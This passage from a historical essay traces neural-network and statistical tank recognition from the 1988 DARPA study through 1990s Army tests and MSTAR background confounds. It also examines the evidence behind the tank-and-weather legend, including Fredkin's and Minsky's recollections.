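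The applications panel heard about 77 systems and picked 11 for closer review. The developers of those 11 wrote the detailed descriptions. Some panel members also had a commercial interest in the subject. Charles Elbaum of Nestor, a company that made neural network software, sat on the panel, and two of the systems featured in the study's overview were Nestor's.

The 11 systems included a target recognizer, but it had not been deployed in the field. Only four of the 11 were in regular use: a program that assessed loan applicants, a monitor for a light bulb production line, a speech recognizer with a 100-word vocabulary, and a single-neuron device that stabilized long-distance telephone signals.

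AFCEA International Press, the publishing arm of a military electronics association, published the study as a book, DARPA (1988), and reprinted it in 1990. Lincoln Laboratory's technical report is dated March 22, 1989.

### Training several layers at once

A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some very simple rules. For example, it can't turn on when exactly one of two inputs is on and stay off otherwise. If each input alone pushes the sum over the threshold, both together will push it further. A second layer solves this, but in the 1960s nobody had a dependable way to train one, so Philco's engineers calculated their weights from statistics.

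Backpropagation was the missing method for training networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much to correct each weight. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the algorithm was in print by 1974, and several researchers later rediscovered it. Research on neural networks also revived because computers had become cheap enough for researchers to run experiments.

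Threshold units get in the way of this kind of training. A small change to a weight usually leaves the unit's output at 0 or 1, which gives no hint of whether the change helped. Networks trained by backpropagation therefore use units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A common choice is

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

where a sum of 0 gives an output of 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. The slope of this curve at any point is output × (1 − output).

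Suppose that two first-level units feed one output unit. On a picture of a tank, their outputs are 0.8 and 0.5, and the output unit gives them weights of 1 and −1.6. The sum is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the network's output is 0.5 when it should be 1. The correction has four steps:

1. Multiply the error by the slope at the output unit: 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. This is the error signal.
2. Change each of the two weights by the error signal times the output of the unit it comes from. The first rises by 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1 and the second by 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625.
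3. Pass the error signal back through the original weights, and multiply by the slope at each first-level unit. The first unit receives 0.125 × 1 × 0.16 = 0.02, and the second receives 0.125 × (−1.6) × 0.25 = −0.05.
4. Use these two signals to change the first-level weights in the same way as in step 2.

The first unit's output will now be slightly higher on this picture, and the second unit's output, which counts against a tank, will be slightly lower. The program repeats this for every training picture, often thousands of times, usually with smaller steps.

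The study's theory panel noted that a three-layer network can draw a boundary of any shape between two classes. But backpropagation only reduces error on the training set, so the trained network can rely on a confound such as brightness as readily as a classifier fitted with Fisher's formula can.

### A tank behind two trees

The study's overview shows a laser radar image of a tank partly hidden by two trees. A laser radar scans a scene with a laser beam and measures the distance to each point. The trees and other noise had wiped out parts of the tank's edge, and a neural network filled in the missing parts.

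The network was based on the boundary contour system, a model of early vision by Stephen Grossberg of Boston University. Its units respond to edges at particular angles. Each unit competes with its near neighbors and cooperates with more distant ones, so that two pieces of an edge can activate the units in the gap between them.

The laser radar work comes closest, of the work in the overview, to the task in the tank story, but its network only produced an outline for a later program to classify and did not itself decide whether a tank was present. MIT Lincoln Laboratory described it as work in progress and gave no error rate, so readers can't tell how often the network drew an edge that wasn't there. The theory panel wrote that nobody had yet tested Grossberg's model on real images, but the panels worked independently, and this one may not have known about the laser radar work.

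### Ruck's comparison on laser radar images

The technology panel found one careful attempt to compare a neural network with a conventional classifier on tanks. Captain Dennis Ruck carried it out for a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology in Dayton, Ohio, using laser radar images from a nearby Air Force laboratory. Ruck's supervisor, Matthew Kabrisky, presented the institute's laser radar work for the study in December 1987.

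Ruck's system first divided each image into regions by distance and motion and selected the regions that might be vehicles. It then described each region by 22 Zernike moments. These are measurements of shape, like the moments in Rapp's 1970 study, but they stay the same when the object moves, turns or changes size in the image. Ruck also used Fisher's method to reduce the 22 moments to fewer measurements.

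The conventional method was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new image the label of the stored pattern it most resembles. The neural network had two hidden layers between its input and output, and learned by backpropagation.

| Classifier | Measurements | Tanks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 10, derived from the moments | 76.5% |
| Neural network | All 22 moments | 86.4% |
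| Neural network | 4, derived from the moments | 59.1% |

The network's best result was about 10 points above the nearest-neighbor classifier's, but the two methods used different measurements. Changing the measurements changed the network's score by 27 points. The technology panel pointed out that a fair comparison would have required giving the nearest-neighbor classifier all 22 moments too.

The panel did not report how many tanks were in the test set, but the network's two scores are exactly what 19 and 13 tanks out of 22 would produce. No number of tanks out of 22 gives 76.5 percent, although 13 out of 17 does. A single test set would need at least 132 tanks to produce all three figures, almost three times the number used for training. Ruck therefore probably scored the two methods on different sets of tanks, and the network's lead may be only about two tanks.

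The training set was also small and consisted mostly of tanks. The panel reported 57 images: 47 of tanks, six of jeeps, four of fuel tankers and four of trucks. These add up to 61, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The larger network had about 16,600 weights, or nearly 300 for each training image. The nearest-neighbor classifier did poorly on the other vehicles, and the panel gave no score for the network on them. The network's score on tanks alone doesn't show that it could distinguish them from other vehicles, because a program that always answered "tank" would have scored 100 percent.

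The weather is unlikely to explain these results, because a laser radar supplies its own light and the classifiers received only measurements of shape. Unlike the earliest Maryland classifiers, the network also could not have relied on each vehicle's apparent size, because the moments did not depend on size. It could still have learned something peculiar to this collection, such as the angles from which the tanks happened to appear.

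The panel considered the data inadequate for measuring how well the vehicle types could be told apart. It judged the network competitive with the older method on tanks but slower to set up, because training took 26,650 iterations. It saw no "radically improved approach to target recognition."

### A cylinder and a rock

The study had better data for sonar. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network on echoes from two objects on a sandy seabed, a metal cylinder and a rock, each about five feet long. They used 104 echoes for training and another 104 for testing. The network classified about 90 percent correctly, compared with 82.7 percent for the nearest-neighbor classifier and 88 percent for the one person tested on echoes selected the same way.

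The technology panel noted that, in theory, the best possible classifier can at most halve the error rate of a nearest-neighbor classifier that has plenty of data. A better conventional classifier might therefore have cut the error rate from 17.3 percent to about 8.6 percent, which would be 91.4 percent accuracy. The network had outperformed one conventional method, but not necessarily the best one.

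The study's overview describes the network from the same experiment as one that "remotely detects undersea mines in shallow waters." The data contained no mines, and the training and test echoes came from the same cylinder and the same rock. The test could not show whether the network would recognize a different cylinder, because anything peculiar to these two objects or the sand around them could have helped it. Gorman and Sejnowski had also selected the 208 echoes from 1,200, partly for signal strength, so the network would probably have scored lower on unselected echoes.

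The technology panel reviewed a well-known neural network for finding the shortest route through a list of cities and concluded that the excitement about it "was not justified." Because the panel was willing to reject a popular claim, its restraint about Ruck's network is more credible, and so is its view that pattern classification was perhaps the best prospect for practical systems.

### How much computing it would take

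The panels measured a network by its number of connections, because a computer does one multiplication and one addition for each. The network that completed the tank's outline had 400,000 units and 17 million connections, and its developers ran it on a VAX, a common laboratory computer. One can estimate how long a single pass through the network would take from the study's figures for the computers of the day.

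| Computer | Connections it could hold | Connections per second | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX | 32 million | 100,000 | 170 seconds |
| Butterfly, 64 processors | 60 million | 8 million | 2.1 seconds |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 64 million | 13 million | 1.3 seconds |
| MX-1/16, still experimental | 50 million | 120 million | 0.14 seconds |
| Cray X-MP | 2 million | 50 million | Network does not fit |

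The units in this kind of network influence one another, so the network needs many passes for each image. At Philco's rate of one photograph every 0.6 seconds, a reconnaissance aircraft would have taken about 280 photographs while the VAX completed one pass.

Ruck's classifier was far smaller, with 16,600 connections. At the study's figure of 25,000 connections per second, an ordinary PC would take about two-thirds of a second to process them. Classifying a vehicle took little computation once it had been separated from its background, the step that Holmes and colleagues had found hardest in 1962.

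MIT Lincoln Laboratory estimated that the simulators then in use could in practice handle at most about 10 million connections per second, roughly a hundredth of its estimate for a fly. The panels expected new chips and optical devices to reach a trillion per second within five or six years. They warned that if they did not, the field would "drift off into the wilderness" again.

### Warnings about data, and no failed tank detector

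The technology panel had trouble finding papers that tested a neural network and a conventional method on the same data under the same conditions. This largely determined which applications it could compare. The theory panel found that machine vision researchers had no common databases, and wanted any new vision program to create them. It also called for graded tasks and tests on real data as early as possible, and it preferred basic research to large demonstrations.

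The theory panel thought researchers should ask, among other things, how well a classifier performs on data outside its training set and whether its response stays the same when irrelevant features of the input change. Checking whether changes in daylight affected the response would have shown the flaw in the network in the tank story, but the panel, unlike Bhanu, did not specify what conditions the test images should cover.

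Neither the study's overview nor its comparison of laser radar and sonar classifiers mentions a tank detector that failed because of the weather or any other confound. Such a story would have fit naturally in the overview, which includes a short history of how neural networks lost support. The overview attributes the loss to Minsky and Seymour Papert's demonstration that a single-layer perceptron could not learn certain rules, after which DARPA largely turned to other kinds of artificial intelligence.

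This is only weak evidence that no such failure occurred. The history is brief and not very accurate, since it dates the "wilderness years" from 1960, when the Army and CIA projects were just beginning. The overview also presents neural networks as deserving another chance, and an embarrassing failure would not have helped that case. But the panels included people from the Army and Air Force and interviewed hundreds of researchers, so someone on the study should have heard of a well-known failure.

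### An eight-year plan and a two-year program

Lupo wrote in the foreword that he expected neural networks to be the next major advance in computing. *Military Funding*, a web page that draws on an essay by Tyler Folsom, reports that DARPA proposed in 1988 to spend $390 million over eight years. A magazine article of the time, reprinted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, gives the figure as $400 million. The proposal identified seven defense applications, all of them complex sonar, radar or infrared systems.

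About a year after DARPA commissioned the study, The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that the agency was about to announce a two-year program of "seed" grants. The long-term aim was to explore what advantages neural networks had over conventional computers. DARPA later funded trials that compared the two on military targets.

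## Neural networks tested on infrared and radar images of tanks, 1989 to 1999

After the DARPA study, money for neural networks was easy to get for some years. The physicist Leonid Perlovsky of the Air Force Research Laboratory recalled in Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008), "You would say 'neural networks,' and you would get funding." Officials considered using a network to recognize targets from the Comanche, an Army helicopter that never went into service. Observers told Defense One that DARPA in particular had spent too much on networks and expected too many results too soon.

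Engineers hoped that networks would reduce the false alarms that Bhanu had complained of in 1986.

### What engineers hoped networks would fix

*Survey of neural network technology for automatic target recognition* (Roth, 1990) appeared in March 1990 in the first issue of a new engineering journal on neural networks. Michael Roth, a physicist at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, reviewed earlier recognition systems and identified neural techniques that might improve them. He wrote more about promising tools than about results with tanks.

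In a shorter article from the same year, *Neural Networks for Automatic Target Recognition*, Roth linked the high false-alarm rates of existing systems to changes in how targets and backgrounds look, for example when the light or the viewing angle changes. He hoped that a network could learn these variations from examples, so that engineers would not have to write rules for every target and environment. A network could also combine very different measurements, such as a target's size and the presence of hot spots, when nobody knew how to weigh one against the other.

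To deal with lighting, Roth proposed working from an object's three-dimensional shape, which stays the same in sun and shade. A program can estimate the shape from two pictures taken at different angles, because nearer points shift more between the pictures than distant ones. His demonstration used two views of a model ship taken 10 degrees apart and produced depths only at scattered edges. Lighting would still have had some effect, since shadows help determine which edges a program can find.

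Roth also mentioned that if each input is a named measurement, an engineer can check which measurements matter to a network by looking at its trained weights. A large weight on average brightness would be a warning that the network may have learned to recognize the weather. The check is much less useful for a network that receives the raw image, because no single input then represents the weather.

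In *New Directions in Missile Guidance*, Boone, Constantikes and three more of Roth's colleagues tried this kind of inspection on ships. They trained a network by backpropagation on radar profiles, which show how strongly a ship reflects the signal at each point along its length. They described each profile either by its Fourier magnitudes, which record how much coarse and fine variation it contains, or by five simple measurements, such as its length and number of peaks. The five measurements were more reliable when the engineers added noise to the test profiles or changed the ship's angle. But the conventional classifiers in the noise test received only the Fourier magnitudes, so only the network had a choice of inputs, as in Ruck's comparison on laser radar images.

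In *Neural Networks for Vehicle Detection and Classification*, Burel and Catros of the French electronics company Thomson-CSF reported about 92 percent correct classification on infrared images of vehicles. They trained on 1,000 examples, roughly 18 times as many as Ruck had. This rate does not measure false alarms on whole frames.

In 1995 the journal *Neural Networks* published a special issue on target recognition. In that issue, *Neural Networks for Automatic Target Recognition* (Rogers, 1995) stated that no general-purpose recognizer existed and that the work it reviewed, although demonstrated on military data, was only proof of principle.

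Another paper in the issue, *Cueing, feature discovery, and one-class learning for synthetic aperture radar* (Koch, Moya and colleagues, 1995), addressed the practically endless variety of things that are not targets, a difficulty Murray had noticed in 1961. It used one-class learning, in which a classifier learns what targets look like and rejects whatever is too different. Such a classifier can't learn the contrast between sunny tanks and cloudy woods, since it does not train on the woods. But if every target in the training set stands on short grass, it may learn short grass as part of a target's appearance.

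### Lincoln Laboratory's radar system

Lincoln Laboratory, which had run the DARPA study, filled the spring 1993 issue of the Lincoln Laboratory Journal with its own work on target recognition. Much of it used synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, which builds a detailed image from the echoes that an aircraft collects along its flight path. The radar supplies its own signal and works at night and through cloud, so an overcast sky does not darken the image.

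Leslie Novak and two colleagues described the laboratory's main system, which worked in three stages:

1. A prescreener marked bright spots. Its threshold had to be low to catch most of the targets, so it also marked a great many other things.
2. A discriminator measured each spot and rejected those that did not look like vehicles. The engineers chose its measurements from a pool of 15.
3. A classifier compared what was left with stored images of each target type, seen from many directions, and picked the type with the best match.

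The second and third stages together removed about 99 of every 100 false alarms from the prescreener.

None of these stages was a neural network. The discriminator used a quadratic formula, the kind that Philco's engineers had thought required more samples than they had. The classifier, a template matcher, did surprisingly badly on some types of target because the radar had viewed them from a slightly different position than in the best-matching stored image. Another group at the laboratory corrected this by using three-dimensional information about the target to produce a better reference image.

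The laboratory used neural networks in separate projects. Allen Waxman's group modeled its networks on biological vision, especially that of the macaque monkey. The networks sorted unlabeled views of an object into groups. The researchers had first used them to recognize aircraft in ordinary images, then modified them to recognize military vehicles in SAR images. In another project, Kolodzy combined a neural network with statistical and model-based methods in a system for laser radar and infrared images.

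Dan Dudgeon and Richard Lacoss, who introduced the issue, thought networks might discover differences between targets that engineers had missed. They added that performance on new data depends on how representative the training data are. They saw the challenge as doing well over the whole range of targets and backgrounds with limited examples, and expected the most successful systems to combine several techniques.

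### The Army's tests and its verdict in 1997

By 1997 the Army had evaluated more than 75 recognition systems, most of them at its night vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reviewed the results. Because the Army ran the tests, developers could not choose images that suited their own machines, a practice the CIA's contractor had complained of in 1966.

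Many of the tests used a model landscape built at 1:400 scale. The staff painted its vehicles, rocks and trees by hand so that a television picture of it, with black and white reversed, resembled an infrared image. They could show the same scene to every system, even years apart. They also controlled each target's contrast with its surroundings and could present the same ground with and without vehicles under identical conditions. That control removed the confound in the tank story, though tests on a fixed landscape can't measure how a system would perform in a climate or terrain that the model leaves out. Ratches and colleagues reported that systems performed about equally well on the model and on real infrared images when the target, range and temperatures matched.

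C. P. Walters tested people and machines on the same images. The images had little background clutter, meaning few objects that could be mistaken for targets. The machines included statistical classifiers, template matchers and an optical processor.

| Average result | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| False alarms per square degree of view | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Detected targets correctly sorted into 3 types | 70.5% | 66.3% |
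| Detected targets correctly sorted into 8 types | 28.9% | 58.6% |

Machines and people found the same share of the targets, but the machines raised 35 times as many false alarms, or about 33 for a machine and one for a person in a two-by-two-degree view. Machines also had much more trouble distinguishing eight types of vehicle than three. With eight types, they labeled an M60 tank correctly 17 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. They labeled it an M163, an antiaircraft gun on a tracked carrier, 19 percent of the time. People recognized the M60 77 percent of the time.

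Recognition had improved since the early 1980s. The first systems found no more than 70 percent of targets even in low clutter, and identified them only slightly better than chance. Later systems found about 80 percent in low to medium clutter. The improvement was probably larger than the difference between these figures, since the Army had tested the 1984 and 1986 systems on scenes with no clutter because their false-alarm rates were too high for scenes with clutter.

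Those early systems also performed significantly worse on targets or in conditions outside their training data. Published Army research thus describes the same outcome as the tank story, but for statistical classifiers and with a different explanation. Ratches and colleagues blamed designers who had chosen measurements by intuition, without understanding how a scene produces an image. They did not trace the failures to the weather or any other single confound.

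The review mentions neural networks only briefly, as a possible method, still under evaluation, for combining information, and refers readers to Roth's survey of seven years earlier. It credits most of the progress to template matching, models of the targets, and the use of several sensors together. In one desert test, adding radar or laser measurements to infrared images cut false alarms almost tenfold.

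The authors concluded that the best systems were useful to the military where there was little clutter and few kinds of target to tell apart, but that no system could yet operate without a soldier to confirm its answers. They had no theory to predict how well a design would work, or even an agreed way to measure clutter. They wanted a standard set of images that all researchers could use, because secrecy had kept most of the good data from them.

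### MSTAR and the ground around the vehicles

In the late 1990s DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory released such a set of radar images from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) program. Sandia National Laboratories had collected the images with an airborne SAR. The usual test covers ten military vehicles, including two tanks, the Soviet T-62 and T-72. Researchers train a classifier on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees.

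Modern networks get about 99 percent of the test images right. But *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the training and test images show exactly the same vehicles at the same positions on the ground, from nearly the same directions. A T-72 is therefore surrounded by the same patch of grass in both sets, and a classifier can identify the vehicle by recognizing the grass.

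In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how often a network could identify a vehicle from the edges of a radar image alone. Each image was 128 points square with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 points of every training and test image, leaving a frame 16 points wide, or 44 percent of the picture. A network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A smaller network was correct 40 percent of the time with a frame 8 points wide.

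A tall vehicle's radar shadow might extend into the frame and reveal the vehicle, but this is unlikely to explain much of the result. Enlarging the blank square from 64 to 96 points, which hides much more of any shadow, lowered accuracy only from 74.9 to 73.3 percent.

This experiment shows that the ground is enough to identify most of the vehicles, but not whether a network uses the ground when the vehicle is also visible. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on complete images and then blacked out parts of the test images. According to Shaya, the network's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent when they hid the ground, and to 27 percent when they hid the vehicle. Some of that loss may come from the black areas themselves, which were not in the training images.

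In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the ground each contributed to correct answers. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. The method adds the parts of the image in every possible order and averages how much each part raises the network's score for the right answer.

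Suppose an image has just two parts, the ground and the vehicle, and the score is 0 for a blank image, 4 for the ground alone, 6 for the vehicle alone and 12 for both. The ground adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 5. The vehicle adds 6 or 8, so its value is 7. The ground gets 5/12 of the credit, or about 42 percent.

In the eight networks that Li and colleagues examined, the ground's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent, and in four of them it was larger than the vehicle's. The network with the highest test score, 98.2 percent, also relied most on the ground.

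The researchers found part of the reason in the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to that of the ground, which they expressed in decibels:

ratio = 20 log₁₀(vehicle average / ground average)

A vehicle four times as bright as its surroundings has a brightness ratio of 12 decibels. The ratio differed from one type of vehicle to another but was similar in training and testing, so it helped identify the type. The height, density and moisture of the grass affect how strongly the ground reflects radar. When the researchers rescaled the ground's brightness at random so that every type had a ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, the networks relied less on the ratio. The larger networks still used the ground's texture, which rescaling does not change.

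Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using the shared background. Yet Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on recognizing targets in SAR images still relied on MSTAR. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes learning from MSTAR's background as a common pitfall.

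### What a test at one site can establish

A score of 99 percent on more than 3,000 MSTAR test images cannot be luck. It shows that the network can tell these particular vehicles apart, where they stood, from almost the same angles as in training. The standard test does not include a T-72 that the network had never trained on, or the same T-72 after someone had driven it across the field, so the score does not show that the network would recognize either.

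The vehicles themselves can still be distinguished with little or no background. Shaya's network got 98.5 percent right when given only a central square of 64 by 64 points. That square includes some ground, but Shaya cites an earlier study that cut out the vehicles along their outlines and still got 97.2 percent. The networks could have recognized the vehicles without the grass, but the test did not require them to.

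Liu and colleagues imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya ran two tests on their images. In the first, training and test images came from the same mixture of scenes. In the second, which tested the network on unfamiliar terrain, it trained on sandstone and bare soil, then had to recognize vehicles in a factory area, a town and woodland.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Ground mostly blanked out | Guessing |
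|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| 40 types, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| 40 types, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The ground misled the network on new scenes, and hiding most of it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The network had scored 96.8 percent on fresh images from its training scenes, 74 points higher than on the new scenes, so hiding the ground recovered only about a ninth of the loss. Some background was still visible, since a typical vehicle's box filled only a third of the square that Shaya left uncovered. The new scenes were also more cluttered than the training scenes. Reliance on the ground is therefore a proven cause of part of the failure, but probably not most of it.

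A network that Liu's laboratory had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better. It identified 79.2 percent of the MSTAR vehicles from the surrounding ground alone, 6 percentage points more than Shaya's first network, but only 16.8 percent of the vehicles in new scenes.

Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. When Shaya trained networks on the 40 vehicle types and tested them at a downward angle 15 degrees from the nearest one used in training, they averaged 57 percent, and at 45 degrees they averaged 26 percent. In the MSTAR test, the angle changes by two degrees between training and testing.

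Shaya recommends publishing the ordinary score alongside the score obtained with the vehicle hidden, which takes one extra training run. The people who collect the images could also have a T-72 and a personnel carrier trade places halfway through the flights, so that each patch of grass appears under both labels and no longer identifies either vehicle. Images from a second field, used only for testing, would show whether the classifier works elsewhere.

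## What people of the period later recalled

Shaya could measure how much a network relied on the grass in the MSTAR images because the images are public and anyone can blank out the vehicles. Nobody has done the same for the tank detectors of the 1960s, since most of their photographs and final reports are hard to obtain. The evidence that one of these detectors learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks comes from people who described it decades later, most of whom had only heard about it.

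### A remark from the audience

On February 26, 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who had often retold the tank story. The story "comes from me," Fredkin wrote. He recalled attending a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier where someone gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end of the talk, he said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks was taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to distinguish a bright picture from a dim one.

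Fredkin was well qualified to make this objection. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he had founded a company in the early 1960s that worked on digitizing images, often for military purposes. But he could attest only to the talk and his own remark. He did not report the speaker's answer, or that anyone measured the brightness of the pictures or tried the net on new ones. Branwen argues that if someone had proved Fredkin right, he would probably have heard and would have mentioned it. That is reasonable, but Fredkin might never have heard about a check that proved him wrong.

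Fredkin's claim to be the source of the story is also an inference, because he could remember making the remark but could not have seen other people turn it into a story about a failure. By 2013 the story had been in print for more than twenty years, so he may have unknowingly added details from it to his memory.

Still, some of Fredkin's details probably did not come from the printed versions. His term "random net" sounds like the 1950s and 1960s, and two engineers at Lincoln Laboratory were writing about "randomly connected" nets in 1955. Later tellers generally wrote of a "neural network" or a "perceptron." He also put the tanks in a field, while most tellers hide them among trees.

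### Was the speaker from Philco?

Branwen proposes that Fredkin heard Kanal and Randall of Philco, probably between 1960 and 1963, and guesses that the meeting was at Caltech or the RAND Corporation. A later meeting, the WESCON convention in Los Angeles, fits better. Kanal and Randall presented their work there on August 26, 1964, 48 and a half years before Fredkin's email. Nilsson's history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), lists their talk as paper 8.3, and the program in the GRID-Bulletin (1964), a magazine for California's electrical engineers, places Session 8 at the Statler Hilton Hotel that morning.

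If this was the talk, Fredkin's question did not influence the machine's design. Branwen suggests that it may have prompted the black-and-white processing in Philco's 1964 work, but the group had been considering the Laplacian since 1962.

Philco's test closely resembled the one in the tank story. According to Nilsson, the engineers calculated the weights from 50 images with tanks and 50 without, then tested the system on another 50 of each. In this version, 24 overlapping blocks voted on each image. Every test image with a tank received at least 11 votes and those without received at most 7, so any cutoff between those numbers would have classified all 100 correctly. Kanal and Randall wrote that the performance "exceeded all expectations."

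Several printed versions of the story also have 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, with half of each group kept for testing, and a perfect score on the test. The sponsor matches too, since Philco was working for the Army's electronics laboratory. Fredkin mentioned neither the numbers nor a sponsor, so these similarities connect Philco to the story but don't show that Fredkin heard Philco's talk. They could also be a coincidence, because 50 and 100 are obvious numbers to choose and the earliest known printed version, from 1992, doesn't say how many photographs there were.

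Fredkin's term "random net" poorly describes Philco's machine, which had no random connections and no weights that changed in response to errors. He may have used the phrase loosely for any network of threshold units. The speaker may also have mentioned training, since Nilsson calls the first 100 images a "training sample."

Fredkin may instead have combined two talks. On August 25, the day before Kanal and Randall's session, WESCON held a session called "Learning Systems." One speaker was Roger Stafford of Philco in Newport Beach, south of Los Angeles. According to the abstract in the GRID-Bulletin, Stafford discussed networks with several layers of threshold units that changed their weights after each wrong response. The abstract mentions a computer simulation but no tanks or photographs. Someone who attended both sessions might, half a century later, remember a single talk about a trained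 network that found tanks.

The lighting is harder to explain. Fredkin thought the difference in weather was obvious, but Branwen found the lighting similar in Philco's published pictures. Nilsson adds that the film came from a U-2 flying over Army tank maneuvers at Fort Drum, New York. A U-2 normally flies at about 70,000 feet, above nearly all clouds, so under a solid overcast its camera would photograph the cloud tops instead of the field. Its pictures could still differ in haze or in the height of the sun, and the shadow of a passing cloud could darken part of the ground.

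However, Branwen thought the pictures were taken from a low altitude, where a camera could photograph the ground on an overcast day. Nilsson gave no source for his claim that a U-2 took the pictures. He may have relied on the designers' memories, since he exchanged emails with Harley and Kanal in July 2007. If Nilsson was right about the aircraft, Fredkin either heard a different speaker or was wrong about the weather in Philco's pictures. In the second case, the tank story may have grown out of a mistaken objection.

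Philco's test results can't show whether Fredkin was right. In almost half of the test images, all 24 blocks gave the correct answer. One would expect this if every block had learned to recognize its own part of a tank, but a difference in contrast across the whole picture could also have made the blocks agree.

Nilsson's account of the project does not mention an objection at the talk or a later failure. Harley told Nilsson that outsiders knew so little about the work because the Defense Department sponsored most of it and the reports were not available to the public. Ford had bought Philco in 1961 and closed its research laboratories by 1966. Ford wanted to move the small recognition group to Newport Beach, but when the members all refused, it transferred them to another division and told them to close out their projects.

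In his 2015 post, Kaufman thought it suspicious that nobody who had worked on such a project had come forward to correct the record. Harley's explanation makes their silence less surprising, at least for Philco.

### Other candidates

Other projects of the period match parts of what Fredkin remembered.

| Project | Tanks in photographs | Trained network | Known talk in Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
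| Kanal and Randall, Philco | Yes | No, calculated weights | August 26, 1964 |
| Stafford, Philco | None in the abstract | Yes | August 25, 1964 |
| Mark I Perceptron, Cornell | No, drawn silhouettes of other targets | Yes, with random detectors | None |
| CIA slit scanner, 1966 | Yes | Yes | None |

The Mark I is the best match for a "random net," but Murray did not test it on photographs of tanks. The engineers who tested the CIA scanner did train a classifier on such photographs, but they were writing for an intelligence agency and had no impressive result for a listener to attribute to some other cause.

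Fredkin may also have heard a speaker from one of the aerospace companies. Besides Philco, Nilsson names Douglas Aircraft, General Dynamics, Lockheed, and Ford's Aeronutronic Division in Newport Beach as having large research programs on finding targets in aerial photographs and related problems. His example of Aeronutronic's work is a 1967 paper by Hawkins and Munsey on an "adaptive system." Hawkins and Munsey had also built the film-based car finder. Nilsson does not describe what these companies' systems did with tanks.

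Kanal and Randall are the only people known to have presented a tank detector in Los Angeles at about the right time, so they are the most likely speakers. But no known record shows that Fredkin attended WESCON, and the lighting he described does not match what others have written about Philco's pictures.

### Minsky's two rolls of film

Marvin Minsky told his version in *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a Web of Stories video interview recorded in January 2011. He began with a different mistake, which he said he had found himself. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky noticed that in one corner of the page, one group had a single whole note where the other usually had four quarter notes. He told his friend, who checked the data and reported that Minsky had guessed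 right.

This is a much better account than Fredkin's, because Minsky examined the data and the machine's owner confirmed his guess. But going through the scores could show only that the corner was enough to separate the two groups, not that the perceptron had used it. To find out, the friend would have had to cover the corner and see whether the machine began to make mistakes. Minsky did not say whether his friend tried this.

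Minsky then said that something similar had happened at "one of our research institutions" in the United States. A perceptron with a military purpose had learned to distinguish pictures of a forest with camouflaged tanks from pictures without them, and it was right every time. A few hours later, the researchers were embarrassed to discover that someone had developed the two rolls of film differently. One set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was just measuring the total light.

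Here Minsky did not claim to have been present or to have seen the pictures. He gave no names or date, and he did not explain how the researchers found the mistake. His version also disagrees with Fredkin's about the cause, since a difference in developing has nothing to do with the weather.

Minsky had apparently been telling a version of the story for years. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports that in 2017 Tom White remembered hearing one in Minsky's classes at MIT about twenty years earlier, with the added detail that the results were "classified." Kanal had written in 1991 that the Army classified Philco's final reports, so this detail could have come from a real project, but someone could also have added it to explain why the story had no source.

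Minsky and Fredkin were colleagues at MIT, so Minsky may have heard the story from Fredkin. Their accounts therefore can't count as two independent reports of the same event.

### Pigeons, a lecture and missile seekers

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also includes recollections from people who said they encountered the story, or a similar one, before 1992. Chris Brew wrote in October 2017 that he had heard it in 1984, with pigeons in place of the neural network. If his date is right, the story was circulating eight years before its earliest known appearance in print, and before neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s. That would fit an origin in the 1960s, but also an older story about animals that someone later adapted to machines. Brew was recalling a story he had heard 33 years earlier, so his account is evidence only of when people were telling it, not of whether the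 experiment happened.

An anonymous reader told Branwen about a lecture in a 1990 master's course on knowledge-based systems, "almost certainly" by Libor Spacek. The lecturer described the failure of a tank recognizer to show why the context of the data matters. He added that because he came from Czechoslovakia, he expected to see tanks on a motorway, while most British people did not. This vivid detail makes the memory of the lecture more believable, but not the failure itself, because the reader did not say where the lecturer had learned of it.

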